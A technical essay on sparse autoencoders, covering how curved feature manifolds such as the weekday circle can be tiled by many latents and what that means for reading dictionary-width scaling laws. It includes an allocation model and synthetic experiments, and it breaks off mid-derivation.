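# Manifold tiling and the scaling laws of sparse autoencoders

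## Sparse autoencoders, curved features and loss curves

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. At every layer, the language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of a word) into a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more properties than it has neurons. This is possible if each property has its own direction in activation space, the directions overlap a little, and few of the properties are present at once. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the properties again by learning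 a large dictionary of directions and rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few of them.

Since 2023 researchers have scaled these dictionaries from hundreds of entries to tens of millions, and the remaining error falls along a smooth curve as the dictionary grows. The error may fall because a larger dictionary picks up properties that a smaller one missed, or because it cuts a few curved properties into finer pieces, and the curve can look the same either way.

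### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Take an activation vector $x$. The autoencoder has $N$ units, its latents, and $N$ is the dictionary width. An encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant vector (a bias), and applies a nonlinearity $\sigma$ that sets most of the $N$ results to zero:

$$\hat f = \sigma(W_e x + b_e)$$

A decoder then builds an approximation of $x$ out of the few numbers that survive:

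$$\hat x = W_d \hat f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is a direction that belongs to one latent. When the latent is active, the decoder adds that direction to the reconstruction, scaled by the latent's activation. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda\, S(\hat f)$$

averaged over a great many activation vectors. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion of them, from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. $S$ is a penalty on activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without some limit on activity the exercise would be pointless, because an autoencoder with two latents per neuron, one for positive values and one for negative, could copy its input exactly and reveal nothing about the network.

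The original way to impose sparsity is the L1 penalty. The nonlinearity is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $S$ is the sum of the activations. As a side effect, the penalty shrinks all activations. For example, if the right activation for some latent is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the activation is 0.95, because raising it to 1 would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error.

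JumpReLU autoencoders avoid the shrinkage by giving each latent a learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, values above it pass through unchanged, and the penalty depends on the number of active latents (called L0), whatever their size. TopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) keep the $k$ largest encoder outputs for each input, set the rest to zero, and train on reconstruction error alone. This lets them fix the sparsity in advance instead of searching for the $\lambda$ that produces it. "Loss" therefore means different things in different papers, because an L1 loss usually includes the penalty, while a TopK loss is only the reconstruction error at a stated $k$.

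### Features, latents and the circle of weekdays

Early papers called the units of the autoencoder "features". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million "features" from the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The term is unfortunate because it assumes that the units match the model's own features, which nobody has shown. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the units "latents" for this reason. It adds that the experimenter chooses the width, which is the number of latents, while the number of features is unknown. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the latents did not activate on a sample of ten million tokens, so 34 million is not a count of the features inside Claude.

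A feature, then, is a property that the network itself represents, present on a small share of inputs. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write the activation vector as a sum of features,

$$x = \sum_i S_i f_i$$

where $S_i$ is the small subspace in which feature $i$ lives and $f_i$ is its value there, zero on most inputs. If the subspace has one dimension, the feature is a direction with a strength, and one latent can carry it. If it has two or more, the values of the feature can trace out a shape.

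The standard example of a curved feature is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) took sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, grouped latents that point in nearly the same direction, and examined what each group reconstructs by itself. In one group's reconstructions, the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and in another's, the months do.

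The circle affects the model's answers. Mistral 7B solves 31 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is", and overwriting only the position on the circle in an early layer changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. The paper counts a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent and so fail this test, while a one-of-many code for dog breeds fails because the breeds exclude one another.

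A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curved, continuous shape in several dimensions. Researchers now dispute whether the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lands slightly towards Sunday and "very late" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle also represented the times between days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found it tiny. Clock times moved the position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. When they steered the activation around the circle at constant speed in an early layer, the model's output barely changed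 near each day and changed quickly between days.

They conclude that the model holds seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. They caution that the link between low sensitivity and genuine states is not well understood, and that day names are discrete to begin with, so a quantity like colour could behave differently. I think the weekday case is weaker evidence for continuous manifolds than its fame suggests, though it is still good evidence that a feature can need more than one direction.

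The distinction affects how many latents are useful in a dictionary. For seven points on a circle, about seven latents are useful, and an eighth adds almost nothing. For a continuous circle, many more can be useful.

### Covering a circle with latents

Suppose the values of a feature lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a TopK autoencoder may use only one latent at a time. If it has four latents, pointing north, east, south and west, each covers the 90-degree arc nearest to it. The autoencoder reconstructs a point due north exactly. A point to the north-east is 45 degrees from the nearest latent, so the squared error is half of the point's squared length.

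With eight latents the arcs shrink to 45 degrees and the worst point loses about 15 per cent; with 24 they shrink to 15 degrees and it loses less than 2 per cent. The squared error averaged around the circle falls from 0.18 with four latents to 0.050 with eight and 0.006 with 24. In this tiling, all 24 latents describe one feature, so an analyst who treated each latent as a separate feature would count 24.

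If two latents may be active together, the original four can reconstruct every direction without tiling, because north-east, for example, is an equal mixture of north and east. This basis solution uses about two latents per dimension, since activations cannot be negative, and adding more does not improve reconstruction. Sparsity pressure, however, favours tiling. Under an L1 penalty, the activations for the north-east point sum to 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 in the basis solution, but only to 1 if a latent points straight at it.

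Engels and colleagues argued this in 2024. They expected a dictionary to learn many latents for a single circle, and their search for groups of similar latents depends on that expectation. Michaud and colleagues later trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. They show solutions with 4, 8 and 24 latents. The arc where each latent is active narrows as latents are added, and the total loss falls slowly until the circle has dozens of latents.

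The gain from each step was slight. The toy circle also has a fixed radius, but in GPT-2 the radius of the weekday circle varies with the intensity of the feature, and Engels and colleagues compare the whole shape to a cone. Michaud and colleagues think this kind of variation is probably the strongest argument against harmful tiling occurring in practice.

Halving the width of the patches takes twice as many latents on a circle, four times as many on the surface of a ball, and $2^m$ times as many on an $m$-dimensional surface.

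Tiling resembles what Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting, in which a latent for a discrete concept in a small dictionary often gives way to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "math", which may split into "algebra" and "geometry". People can at least identify a border between algebra and geometry, whereas the borders between arcs of a smooth circle depend on the training run and could fall elsewhere in a second one.

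### What a loss curve can mean

A power law is a relation of the form

$$L(N) = C\,N^{-w}$$

in which the exponent $w$ sets how fast the loss falls. Multiplying the width by some factor always divides the loss by the same amount, wherever one starts. Take a dictionary of 1,000 latents with a loss of 0.40. If $w$ is 0.5, a tenfold increase in width divides the loss by about 3.2, so it is 0.126 at 10,000 latents and 0.040 at 100,000. If $w$ is 0.1, the same two steps give 0.318 and 0.252. With both axes logarithmic the curve is a straight line, and $w$ is its steepness.

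When researchers write that the loss scales with dictionary width, they mean that they trained dictionaries of different widths $N$ on the same activations and found losses close to such a line. Real curves bend, and Gao and colleagues got much better fits by adding a constant, a loss floor that no amount of width removes at a given sparsity. Some curves also plot loss against a quantity other than width. Templeton and colleagues fit a power law in computing budget, and both the number of latents and the length of training grow with that budget, so the exponent doesn't measure the effect of width alone.

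The power law has a natural explanation, which was the usual one in 2023 and 2024. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really made of features, but they found the same features in separately trained models, as would be expected if networks held a finite, discrete set of them. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally has to be before a latent represents it. In 2024, Gao and colleagues reasoned that a model as broadly capable as GPT-4 should need very many sparse features, and trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on its activations.

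Together, these findings suggest that a dictionary learns features in order of frequency, starting with the most common, and that a wider dictionary also learns rarer ones. If feature frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, the loss also falls as a power law in dictionary width.

But the toy circle also gives a power law. Its average error fell almost ninefold as the number of latents rose from 8 to 24, an exponent close to 2, even though there was only one feature to find. Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the loss may fall in this way because latents accumulate on common manifolds while rarer features get none. In their model, whether this happens depends on which falls faster, the frequency of features down the ranking or the loss on a single manifold as it receives more latents. They say they do not know which falls faster in real networks.

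If this concern is right, it most obviously undermines estimates of how many features a model has. Someone who sees new latents appear with every increase in width, while the loss keeps falling, will infer that a huge number of rare features remain undiscovered. Under heavy tiling, the same observations are compatible with a much smaller number of features, some of which the dictionary represents with more and more latents.

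Templeton and colleagues used training loss as a proxy for dictionary quality because dictionaries with low loss tended to have interpretable latents, though they acknowledged that the proxy was imperfect. Gao and colleagues describe a case where it fails. An infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing a latent at every point, but it would be uninteresting. Tiling is a small, local version of this, in which the autoencoder places many latents along a single manifold.

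It is also unclear when two scaling results can be compared. A steeper curve for one model or layer might reflect better training, a different distribution of features, or just a differently shaped manifold. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (*The Geometric Wall*, 2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 public dictionaries across all 68 layers of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They found that the geometry of the activations predicts how the width exponent varies across layers, including variation that depth alone does not reliably capture.

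## The allocation model: how a dictionary divides its latents among features

A latent that covers another arc of the weekday circle is not available for a rarer feature. Which use lowers the loss more depends on how common each feature is and how much another latent would reduce the loss on the circle. Michaud and colleagues treat this as an allocation problem: given $N$ latents and features that occur at different rates, how many latents should each feature receive to minimize the total loss? The answer depends on the frequency exponent α, which describes how fast feature frequency falls with rank, and the tiling exponent β, which describes how fast the loss on a single feature falls as it receives more latents.

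### Splitting the loss feature by feature

The model treats each activation vector as a sum of sparse features, with feature $i$ present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs. It assumes that each latent in the trained dictionary serves one feature, and so is active only when that feature is present. It also assumes that the latent's decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are orthogonal.

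Take an input with two features present, a weekday (a point in a plane) and French text (a single direction). Only weekday latents and French latents can be active. The weekday latents reconstruct the point in the plane and leave an error $e_1$ there, and the French latents leave an error $e_2$ along their own line. The squared error of the whole reconstruction is

$$\|e_1 + e_2\|^2 = \|e_1\|^2 + \|e_2\|^2 + 2\,e_1 \cdot e_2$$

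and the last term is zero because the plane and the line are at right angles. The sparsity penalty splits as well, since both L1 and L0 are sums over latents. The loss on this input is therefore the loss the weekday would have caused alone plus the loss the French feature would have caused alone.

Now average over all inputs. Feature $i$ contributes on a share $p_i$ of them, and its average contribution there depends only on the feature's own geometry and on the number of latents $n_i$ that serve it. With $L_i(n_i)$ for the lowest average loss those latents can reach,

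$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Training the autoencoder now amounts to choosing the numbers $n_i$. The split into separate terms holds even when features do not occur independently, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

The loss on a feature without latents is its average squared length, $L_i(0)$, so a rare feature with long vectors can matter more than a common one with short vectors. From here on, the model ranks features by frequency alone, on the assumption that they are about equally large.

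### When one latent is enough

Suppose first that every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength of 1. Without a latent, the feature adds 1 to the loss whenever it is present. One latent can reconstruct the feature, leaving only the sparsity penalty, so the loss drops to about λ. With an L1 penalty, the loss is slightly lower (0.0975 when λ is 0.1) because of the shrinkage described earlier. A second latent does not reduce the loss further.

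Giving a latent to feature $i$ therefore lowers the total loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$. The gain is largest for the commonest feature, so the best dictionary gives one latent to each of the $N$ commonest features, and the discovery count is $D(N) = N$. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(N) = \lambda \sum_{i} p_i + (1-\lambda) \sum_{i > N} p_i$$

The left-hand sum doesn't depend on $N$. It is a loss floor, the penalty that remains even when every feature has its latent. The right-hand sum runs over the features still missing. If frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, an integral approximates it well:

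$$\sum_{i>N} i^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \int_N^\infty i^{-(1+\alpha)}\, di = \frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

So the loss above the floor falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If α is 0.5, a dictionary a hundred times wider has a tenth of the excess loss. The width exponent $w$ equals the frequency exponent α, so a scaling curve measures how quickly features become rare. This is the usual explanation from 2023 and 2024 in mathematical form.

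### When extra latents keep helping

For a feature manifold, the second, tenth and hundredth latents may each lower the loss a little. Michaud and colleagues model the loss on a feature with $n$ latents as a power law, $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$, and for simplicity they give every feature the same $\beta$. A feature with no latents has a loss of 1.

To find the best allocation, treat the $n_i$ as continuous quantities and minimise the loss with a Lagrange multiplier μ for the fixed width:

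$$\sum_i p_i\, n_i^{-\beta} + \mu \Big( \sum_i n_i - N \Big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $n_i$ to zero gives

$$\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)} = \mu$$

The left side is the gain from the last latent on feature $i$. At the optimum this gain is equal for all features that have latents. If it were not, moving a latent from a feature where it gains little to one where it gains more would lower the loss. The multiplier μ is that common gain, and it shrinks as the dictionary grows. Solving for $n_i$,

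$$n_i = \left( \frac{\beta\, p_i}{\mu} \right)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

Common features receive more latents, but less than in proportion to their frequency, because each additional latent on the same manifold brings a smaller improvement. If α is 0.5, the most common feature occurs about 31,600 times as often as the thousandth most common. With β = 1, γ is 0.75 and the most common feature gets 178 times as many latents as the thousandth. With β = 0.25, γ is 1.2 and it gets about 4,000 times as many.

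The formula never reaches zero, but a dictionary can't assign a fraction of a latent. The derivation therefore stops at the rank $i_c$ where $n_i$ has fallen to about 1, and every rarer feature gets nothing. That makes $D(N) \approx i_c$ and $n_i = (i_c/i)^\gamma$, and adding up all the latents gives

$$N = i_c^{\,\gamma} \sum_{i \le i_c} i^{-\gamma}$$

The result depends on whether this sum keeps growing (γ < 1) or converges to a finite value (γ > 1).

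**Discovery regime (α below β).** Here γ is below 1 and the sum grows as $i_c^{\,1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$. The powers of $i_c$ combine to give

$$D(N) \approx (1-\gamma)\,N = \frac{\beta-\alpha}{1+\beta}\, N$$

so the number of features found grows in proportion to width. The missing features contribute a loss of order $i_c^{-\alpha}$, as in the discrete case. The features already found contribute

$$\sum_{i \le i_c} i^{-(1+\alpha)} \left( \frac{i_c}{i} \right)^{-\gamma\beta} = i_c^{-\gamma\beta} \sum_{i \le i_c} i^{-\gamma}$$

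which is also of order $i_c^{-\alpha}$. Since $i_c$ is proportional to $N$, the total loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

The constant in front of $N$ is the share of latents that find new features. Michaud and colleagues call it "a reasonable constant", which is accurate when β is much larger than α, but it shrinks as β approaches α. With α at 0.5, the formula gives one feature for every four latents when β is 1, and one for every sixteen when β is 0.6. A dictionary in this regime can therefore still have far more latents than features it has found.

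**Accumulation regime (β below α).** Now γ is above 1 and the sum converges to a constant, written $\zeta(\gamma)$. So $N \approx \zeta(\gamma)\, i_c^{\,\gamma}$, and

$$D(N) \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

The exponent is below 1, so the share of latents that capture new features tends to zero. The features already captured contribute a loss proportional to $i_c^{-\gamma\beta}$, which scales as $N^{-\beta}$. The missing features contribute a loss proportional to $i_c^{-\alpha}$, which scales as $N^{-\alpha(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ and so falls faster. At large widths the total loss is therefore proportional to $N^{-\beta}$, and nearly all of it comes from features that the dictionary already represents.

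The most common feature takes a fixed share of the latents, $1/\zeta(\gamma)$, at any dictionary width. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, that share is 18 per cent, and the ten most common features together take 44 per cent.

In the borderline case, where the two exponents are equal, the sum grows as a logarithm. The results for large widths, up to constant factors, are:

| Case | Features found, $D(N)$ | Loss |
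|---|---|---|
| Discovery, $\alpha < \beta$ | $N$ | $N^{-\alpha}$ |
| Borderline, $\alpha = \beta$ | $N / \ln N$ | $N^{-\alpha} (\ln N)^{1+\alpha}$ |
| Accumulation, $\beta < \alpha$ | $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ | $N^{-\beta}$ |

The power law $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$ equals 1 at $n = 1$, the same as with no latent, so the first latent on a feature does not reduce the loss. An exact optimum would start each feature with about $(1+\beta)^{1/\beta}$ latents, which is 2 when $\beta = 1$ and approaches 2.7 as $\beta$ approaches 0. This lowers the number of features that receive latents by that factor but does not change the exponents.

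### What the slope can reveal

In both regimes, the loss is a power law in width, and its exponent is the smaller of α and β. A straight line on a log-log plot therefore determines only the smaller of the model's two exponents.

Suppose the measured slope is 0.25. If α is 0.25 and β is larger, a tenfold wider dictionary finds ten times as many features. If β is 0.25, it finds 6.8 times as many when α is 0.5 and only 4.2 times as many when α is 1. The loss curves are the same in all these cases, so measuring the slope more precisely would not tell them apart. That requires other evidence, such as the arrangement of the decoder directions or an independent estimate of how often features occur.

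Even the smaller exponent is hard to measure when the two exponents are close. When α and β are both 0.5, the logarithm in the table flattens the curve, so the local slope at a width of one million is about 0.39 instead of 0.5. An unsubtracted loss floor flattens the curve further.

### Where the model comes from

The algebra predates its use on sparse autoencoders. It combines two explanations of why a neural network's loss falls as a power law as the network grows.

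One geometric explanation comes from *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020), which considers a network approximating a smooth function on a $d$-dimensional space. The paper divides the space into $N$ small cubes of side $s$, so that $N = s^{-d}$. If the approximation is constant within each cube, its error is proportional to $s$, and its squared error to $s^2 = N^{-2/d}$. If it is linear within each cube, its error is proportional to $s^2$, and its squared error to $N^{-4/d}$. Networks with ReLU units compute piecewise linear functions, so the predicted exponent is $4/d$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of directions in which they vary.

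Sharma and Kaplan found that the factor of 4 fitted well when they trained small networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with a controlled number of inputs. It fitted less well for language models, where the measured exponent implied a dimension of about 53 but the activations had a dimension of at least 90. They had allowed for such a gap, because their argument gives an upper bound on the loss, and a function with a simple structure can be easier to approximate than its dimension suggests.

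The other explanation, proposed by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, supposes that a network learns indivisible skills, called quanta, starting with the most often used. If the frequencies of use follow a power law with exponent $1+\alpha$, the loss falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of quanta learned. In a toy task made of 500 separate puzzles with such frequencies, the loss on each puzzle dropped abruptly at some scale, while the average over all of them fell smoothly. The discrete case above is the same calculation with features in place of quanta.

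Their derivation assumes that each sample relies on at most one quantum. In real language models, they found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which suggests that most tokens rely on several quanta. The dictionary model does not need the one-quantum assumption, since an activation vector is a sum of many features. It does require the features to contribute separately to the loss, and orthogonal subspaces guarantee this.

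Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, joins the two explanations. He models a dataset as a lattice of points and links neighbouring points when the same function handles both. With random links, the points form clusters. At a critical density of links the cluster sizes follow a power law, and in a high-dimensional space α is 1 and each cluster has an intrinsic dimension $D$ of 4. A network with $N$ adjustable degrees of freedom divides them among the clusters. The $k$-th cluster contributes a loss of

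$$k^{-(\alpha+1)}\, n_k^{-c/D}$$

where $c$ depends on the approximation: 2 if it is piecewise constant, 4 if it is piecewise linear. This is the allocation problem solved above, with clusters for features, degrees of freedom for latents and $c/D$ for β. When $c/D$ is much larger than α, the solution reduces to the quanta model. When it is much smaller, a few large clusters absorb the capacity and the loss falls at the manifold rate.

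Brill also tested the result by nearest-neighbour regression on simulated clusters, with α at 1, $c$ at 2 and $D$ at 4, well inside what would be the accumulation regime for a dictionary. Among 2,000 random allocations of 500 degrees of freedom, the best lay close to the predicted one, and the measured scaling curves matched the theory. The test confirms the arithmetic, but the regression model had a good deal of help. It was given each point's cluster and, in the scaling runs, the predicted allocation. Each cluster also needed its own fitted scale factor, which ranged from 1 to about 20. The test does not show whether gradient descent finds the best division by itself, in a network or in a sparse autoencoder.

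### How many dimensions a manifold needs

Brill's exponent makes it possible to ask which manifolds could cause trouble. Let $m$ be the intrinsic dimension of a feature manifold, to keep it apart from the discovery count $D(N)$, and set $\beta = c/m$. Accumulation requires β to be below α, so

$$\frac{c}{m} < \alpha \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad m > \frac{c}{\alpha}$$

With $c = 2$ and $α = 0.5$, only manifolds with more than four dimensions accumulate latents. Raising $α$ to 1 lowers this threshold to two dimensions.

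The value of $c$ depends on how many latents can be active together. If only one is active at a time, a point lies at a distance $s$ from the nearest latent direction and the squared error is about $s^2$, so $c$ is 2. The error for the circle in the previous section fell with an exponent close to 2, as $c/m$ predicts for one dimension. If several neighbouring latents can be active together, they can form a small flat patch. A smoothly curved surface deviates from this patch by about $s^2$, so the squared error is about $s^4$. This makes $c$ equal to 4 and doubles the threshold to eight dimensions.

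An L1 penalty brings $c$ back to 2. Two neighbouring latents separated by a small angle $\theta$ can reconstruct the point midway between them exactly, but their activations then sum to about $1 + \theta^2/8$ instead of 1. So even where the reconstruction error is zero, there is an extra penalty, which shrinks with the square of the spacing.

Under this model, the weekday circle is harmless even if it is continuous. Its β would be 2, so latents would pile up on it only if α exceeded 2, a much steeper decline than anyone has proposed for features. Michaud and colleagues tentatively put α between 0.5 and 0.7, based on the firing rates of latents. The risk comes from features that vary in many ways at once.

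The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The geometric argument only bounds the loss from above, so a simply shaped manifold can have a β larger than $c/m$. If its loss curve goes flat after a few latents, it stops gaining them, whatever its dimension. On a sphere, for example, a basis solution reconstructs every point exactly, so further tiling can lower the loss only by reducing the sparsity penalty.

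The value $c/m$ also cannot simply replace a measurement. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, the measured slope of the total loss is about 0.05, several times smaller than $2/m$. Part of the gap may come from the penalty that remains however fine the tiling gets, which adds a constant to $L(n)$. This constant flattens the fitted slope but doesn't change the gain from the next latent, which alone determines the allocation. Fitting the slope without a constant term could therefore overstate the tendency to accumulate.

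### Latents that serve more than one feature

Michaud and colleagues concede that real dictionaries violate their assumptions, for example through absorption. This happens when a latent for a general property stays off on some inputs with that property because a more specific latent has taken over its contribution. A latent for words that begin with S might stay off at "snake" if the latent for snakes also contains the direction for the initial letter.

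Sparsity pressure favours this arrangement. Suppose the "snake" and "begins with S" features are perpendicular and each has strength 1. With separate latents, the activations sum to 2, while a single latent pointing along the combination reconstructs the same vector with an activation of 1.41. Since "snake" always begins with S, the combined latent adds no reconstruction error, so the optimum of the training loss breaks the rule that each latent serves one feature.

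A dictionary may also assign a latent to a pair of common features that often occur together, which lowers the L1 penalty whenever both are present. With λ at 0.1, this reduces the loss by 0.059 per occurrence, whereas a latent for a new feature reduces it by 0.9. A latent for a pair that occurs on one input in 10,000 would therefore reduce the loss more than a latent for any new feature rarer than about one in 150,000. So a very wide dictionary could use latents for combinations of known features even if there were no manifolds, and the result $D(N) = N$ for discrete features holds only as long as latents for new features reduce the loss more than latents for such pairs. The allocation model does not include this effect, which may be hard to distinguish from tiling in practice because the number of latents exceeds the number of features in both cases.

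### Features that overlap

The assumption that all features are at right angles to one another cannot be strictly true. An activation vector in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries, so at most 2,304 directions can be perpendicular to one another, and under superposition there are more features than that.

The damage may still be modest. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02, so the cross term $2\,e_1 \cdot e_2$ is small compared with the squared errors. It can be positive or negative, so much of it should cancel over many pairs of features. The encoder's estimate of one feature also picks up a little of all the others that are present. This adds noise that does not depend on how many latents the feature has, so it acts more like a loss floor than a change in β.

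Related features overlap much more than random ones. Weekdays, months and years, for example, probably occupy related subspaces. When two manifolds share directions, one latent can reduce the error on both, so the latents can't be meaningfully divided into a separate $n_i$ for each manifold.

### Manifolds of different shapes

The equations use the same β for every feature, but β certainly varies between features. When Zaher and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on synthetic manifolds of 4 to 16 dimensions, the manifold's dimension largely determined how fast the error fell as the autoencoders got wider. Real activations presumably contain many discrete features and a few manifolds of various kinds.

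The condition for equal gains still works in that case. Take one manifold, the commonest feature, whose loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$, and let all other features be discrete. The last latent on the manifold gains $\beta p_1 n^{-(1+\beta)}$, while the next discrete feature in the ranking gains about $p_i$, proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n = \beta^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\; i^{\,\gamma}$$

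with the same γ as before. If γ is above 1, the latents on this one manifold eventually outnumber all the discrete features found, as they also do in a simulation by Michaud and colleagues. If there are several manifolds, the one with the smallest β takes the largest share in the end.

The dictionary may have to be very wide, however, before the manifold takes most of its latents. By the formula, the manifold has as many latents as all the other features together once the dictionary has found $\beta^{-1/(\alpha-\beta)}$ of those features. With α at 0.5, that is 256 features if β is 0.25, about 9,500 if β is 0.4, and over eight million if β is 0.45. The manifold's share is large well before that point. With β at 0.45, it holds about 730 latents, or about 42 per cent of the width, by the time the dictionary has found 1,000 other features. With β at 0.55, on the harmless side of the threshold,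 it would hold about 540. At moderate widths, then, manifolds just on either side of the threshold take similar shares of the latents.

### TopK and the price of an active latent

TopK autoencoders break the split differently, because all the features present on an input compete for a fixed budget of $k$ active latents.

Suppose again that the input contains a weekday and French text, and let $k = 2$. If the dictionary tiles the weekday circle with 24 latents, one latent reconstructs the weekday well and the other active latent is free for French. With the basis solution, a weekday midway between two basis directions needs two latents and French needs a third, so one of the three must be left out. The loss on the weekday therefore depends on which other features are present, and can't be described by a curve $L_i(n_i)$ for the weekday alone.

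*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that a latent in a TopK autoencoder can drop out because others outrank it, even when the evidence for its feature is unchanged. The paper measures how reliably latents for rare features stay active when a sentence is paraphrased. This sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the budget rose from 32 to 128, but stayed between 0.570 and 0.589 at widths of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents. Crowding alone can't explain the fall, since a larger budget leaves more room and should therefore raise sensitivity. Still, the budget clearly affects how latents behave, and the allocation model includes only the width.

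A price can restore part of the split. Suppose the limit applies to the average number of active latents over all inputs, and individual inputs may use more or fewer. A Lagrange multiplier τ for this limit turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \tau\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat f\|_0$$

where $\|\hat f\|_0$ is the number of active latents. This is an L0 penalty with weight τ, and an L0 penalty splits by feature. Every feature has its own loss curve again, at a common price per active latent.

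On the circle of radius 1, a tiling with 24 latents has an average squared error of 0.006 and uses one active latent per point. The basis solution has no error but uses two active latents for almost every point. Tiling therefore has the lower loss when τ, the penalty per active latent, exceeds 0.006. For smaller τ, tiling needs more than 24 latents to have the lower loss.

Some autoencoders limit only the average number of active latents per input. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary from one input to the next. These autoencoders reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK autoencoders with the same average sparsity. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) treats sparsity as a problem of dividing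 a limited number of activations among pairs of tokens and latents. Its Mutual Choice variant keeps the largest activations in a batch wherever they occur, because some tokens are harder to reconstruct than others. For these designs, it is reasonable to model the limit as a single penalty per active latent, the same for every input.

In a plain TopK autoencoder, the effective penalty on an active latent differs from input to input. It is high when many features are present and close to zero when few are, so the loss on a feature still depends on the other features present. The penalty also changes with width, including in the batch versions. As a dictionary grows at fixed $k$, it has latents for more of the features present on each input, so more latents compete for the same number of places. The penalty then tends to rise, which favours tiling over the basis solution. The derivation requires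 a single loss curve $L(n)$ for each manifold, but dictionaries of different widths trained at the same $k$ need not follow one.

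## Experiments on synthetic manifolds

The allocation model needs a loss curve $L(n)$ for each feature. Researchers can't measure these curves directly in a language model, because nobody knows exactly which features it contains or what shape they have. With artificial data, they can choose a shape, such as a sphere or a twisted strip, train autoencoders on points drawn from it, and see how the loss falls and how the latents divide the shape. Michaud and colleagues did this with one shape at a time, Bhalla and colleagues with 48 shapes in one dictionary, and Zaher and colleagues with 150 shapes whose dimension and curvature they set independently.

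### Single shapes under an L1 penalty

Michaud and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for every shape and width. Each run took 12,000 steps with 2,048 points per step, about 25 million points in all. The ReLU autoencoders had an L1 penalty with weight λ = 0.1. The researchers multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, so that an autoencoder couldn't avoid the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate.

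The experiments used two kinds of shape. On a hollow sphere, every point has length 1, so points differ only in direction. The circle is the two-dimensional case. In a thick shell, length also varies, from 0.5 to 2.

On hollow spheres, the loss levels off after dozens of latents for the circle but is still falling at 10,000 for higher-dimensional spheres. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, the slope between 100 and 10,000 latents is about 0.05, so a hundred times more latents lower the loss by about a fifth. In thick shells, the loss levels off at about two latents per dimension, or roughly 16 latents in eight dimensions.

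These results have opposite implications. With α between 0.5 and 0.7, a β of 0.05 would put a dictionary well within the accumulation regime, whereas a manifold whose curve flattens stops gaining latents. Neither result can be used directly in the allocation model, because the L1 penalty distorts the slope and the flattening depends on the type of encoder.

### The floor under a penalised loss

An L1 loss cannot fall to zero, however many latents there are. Take a point of length 1 and a reconstruction of length $r$. The reconstruction is a sum of unit directions weighted by activations, and a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, so the activations must total at least $r$. The squared error is at least $(1-r)^2$. The loss on the point is therefore at least

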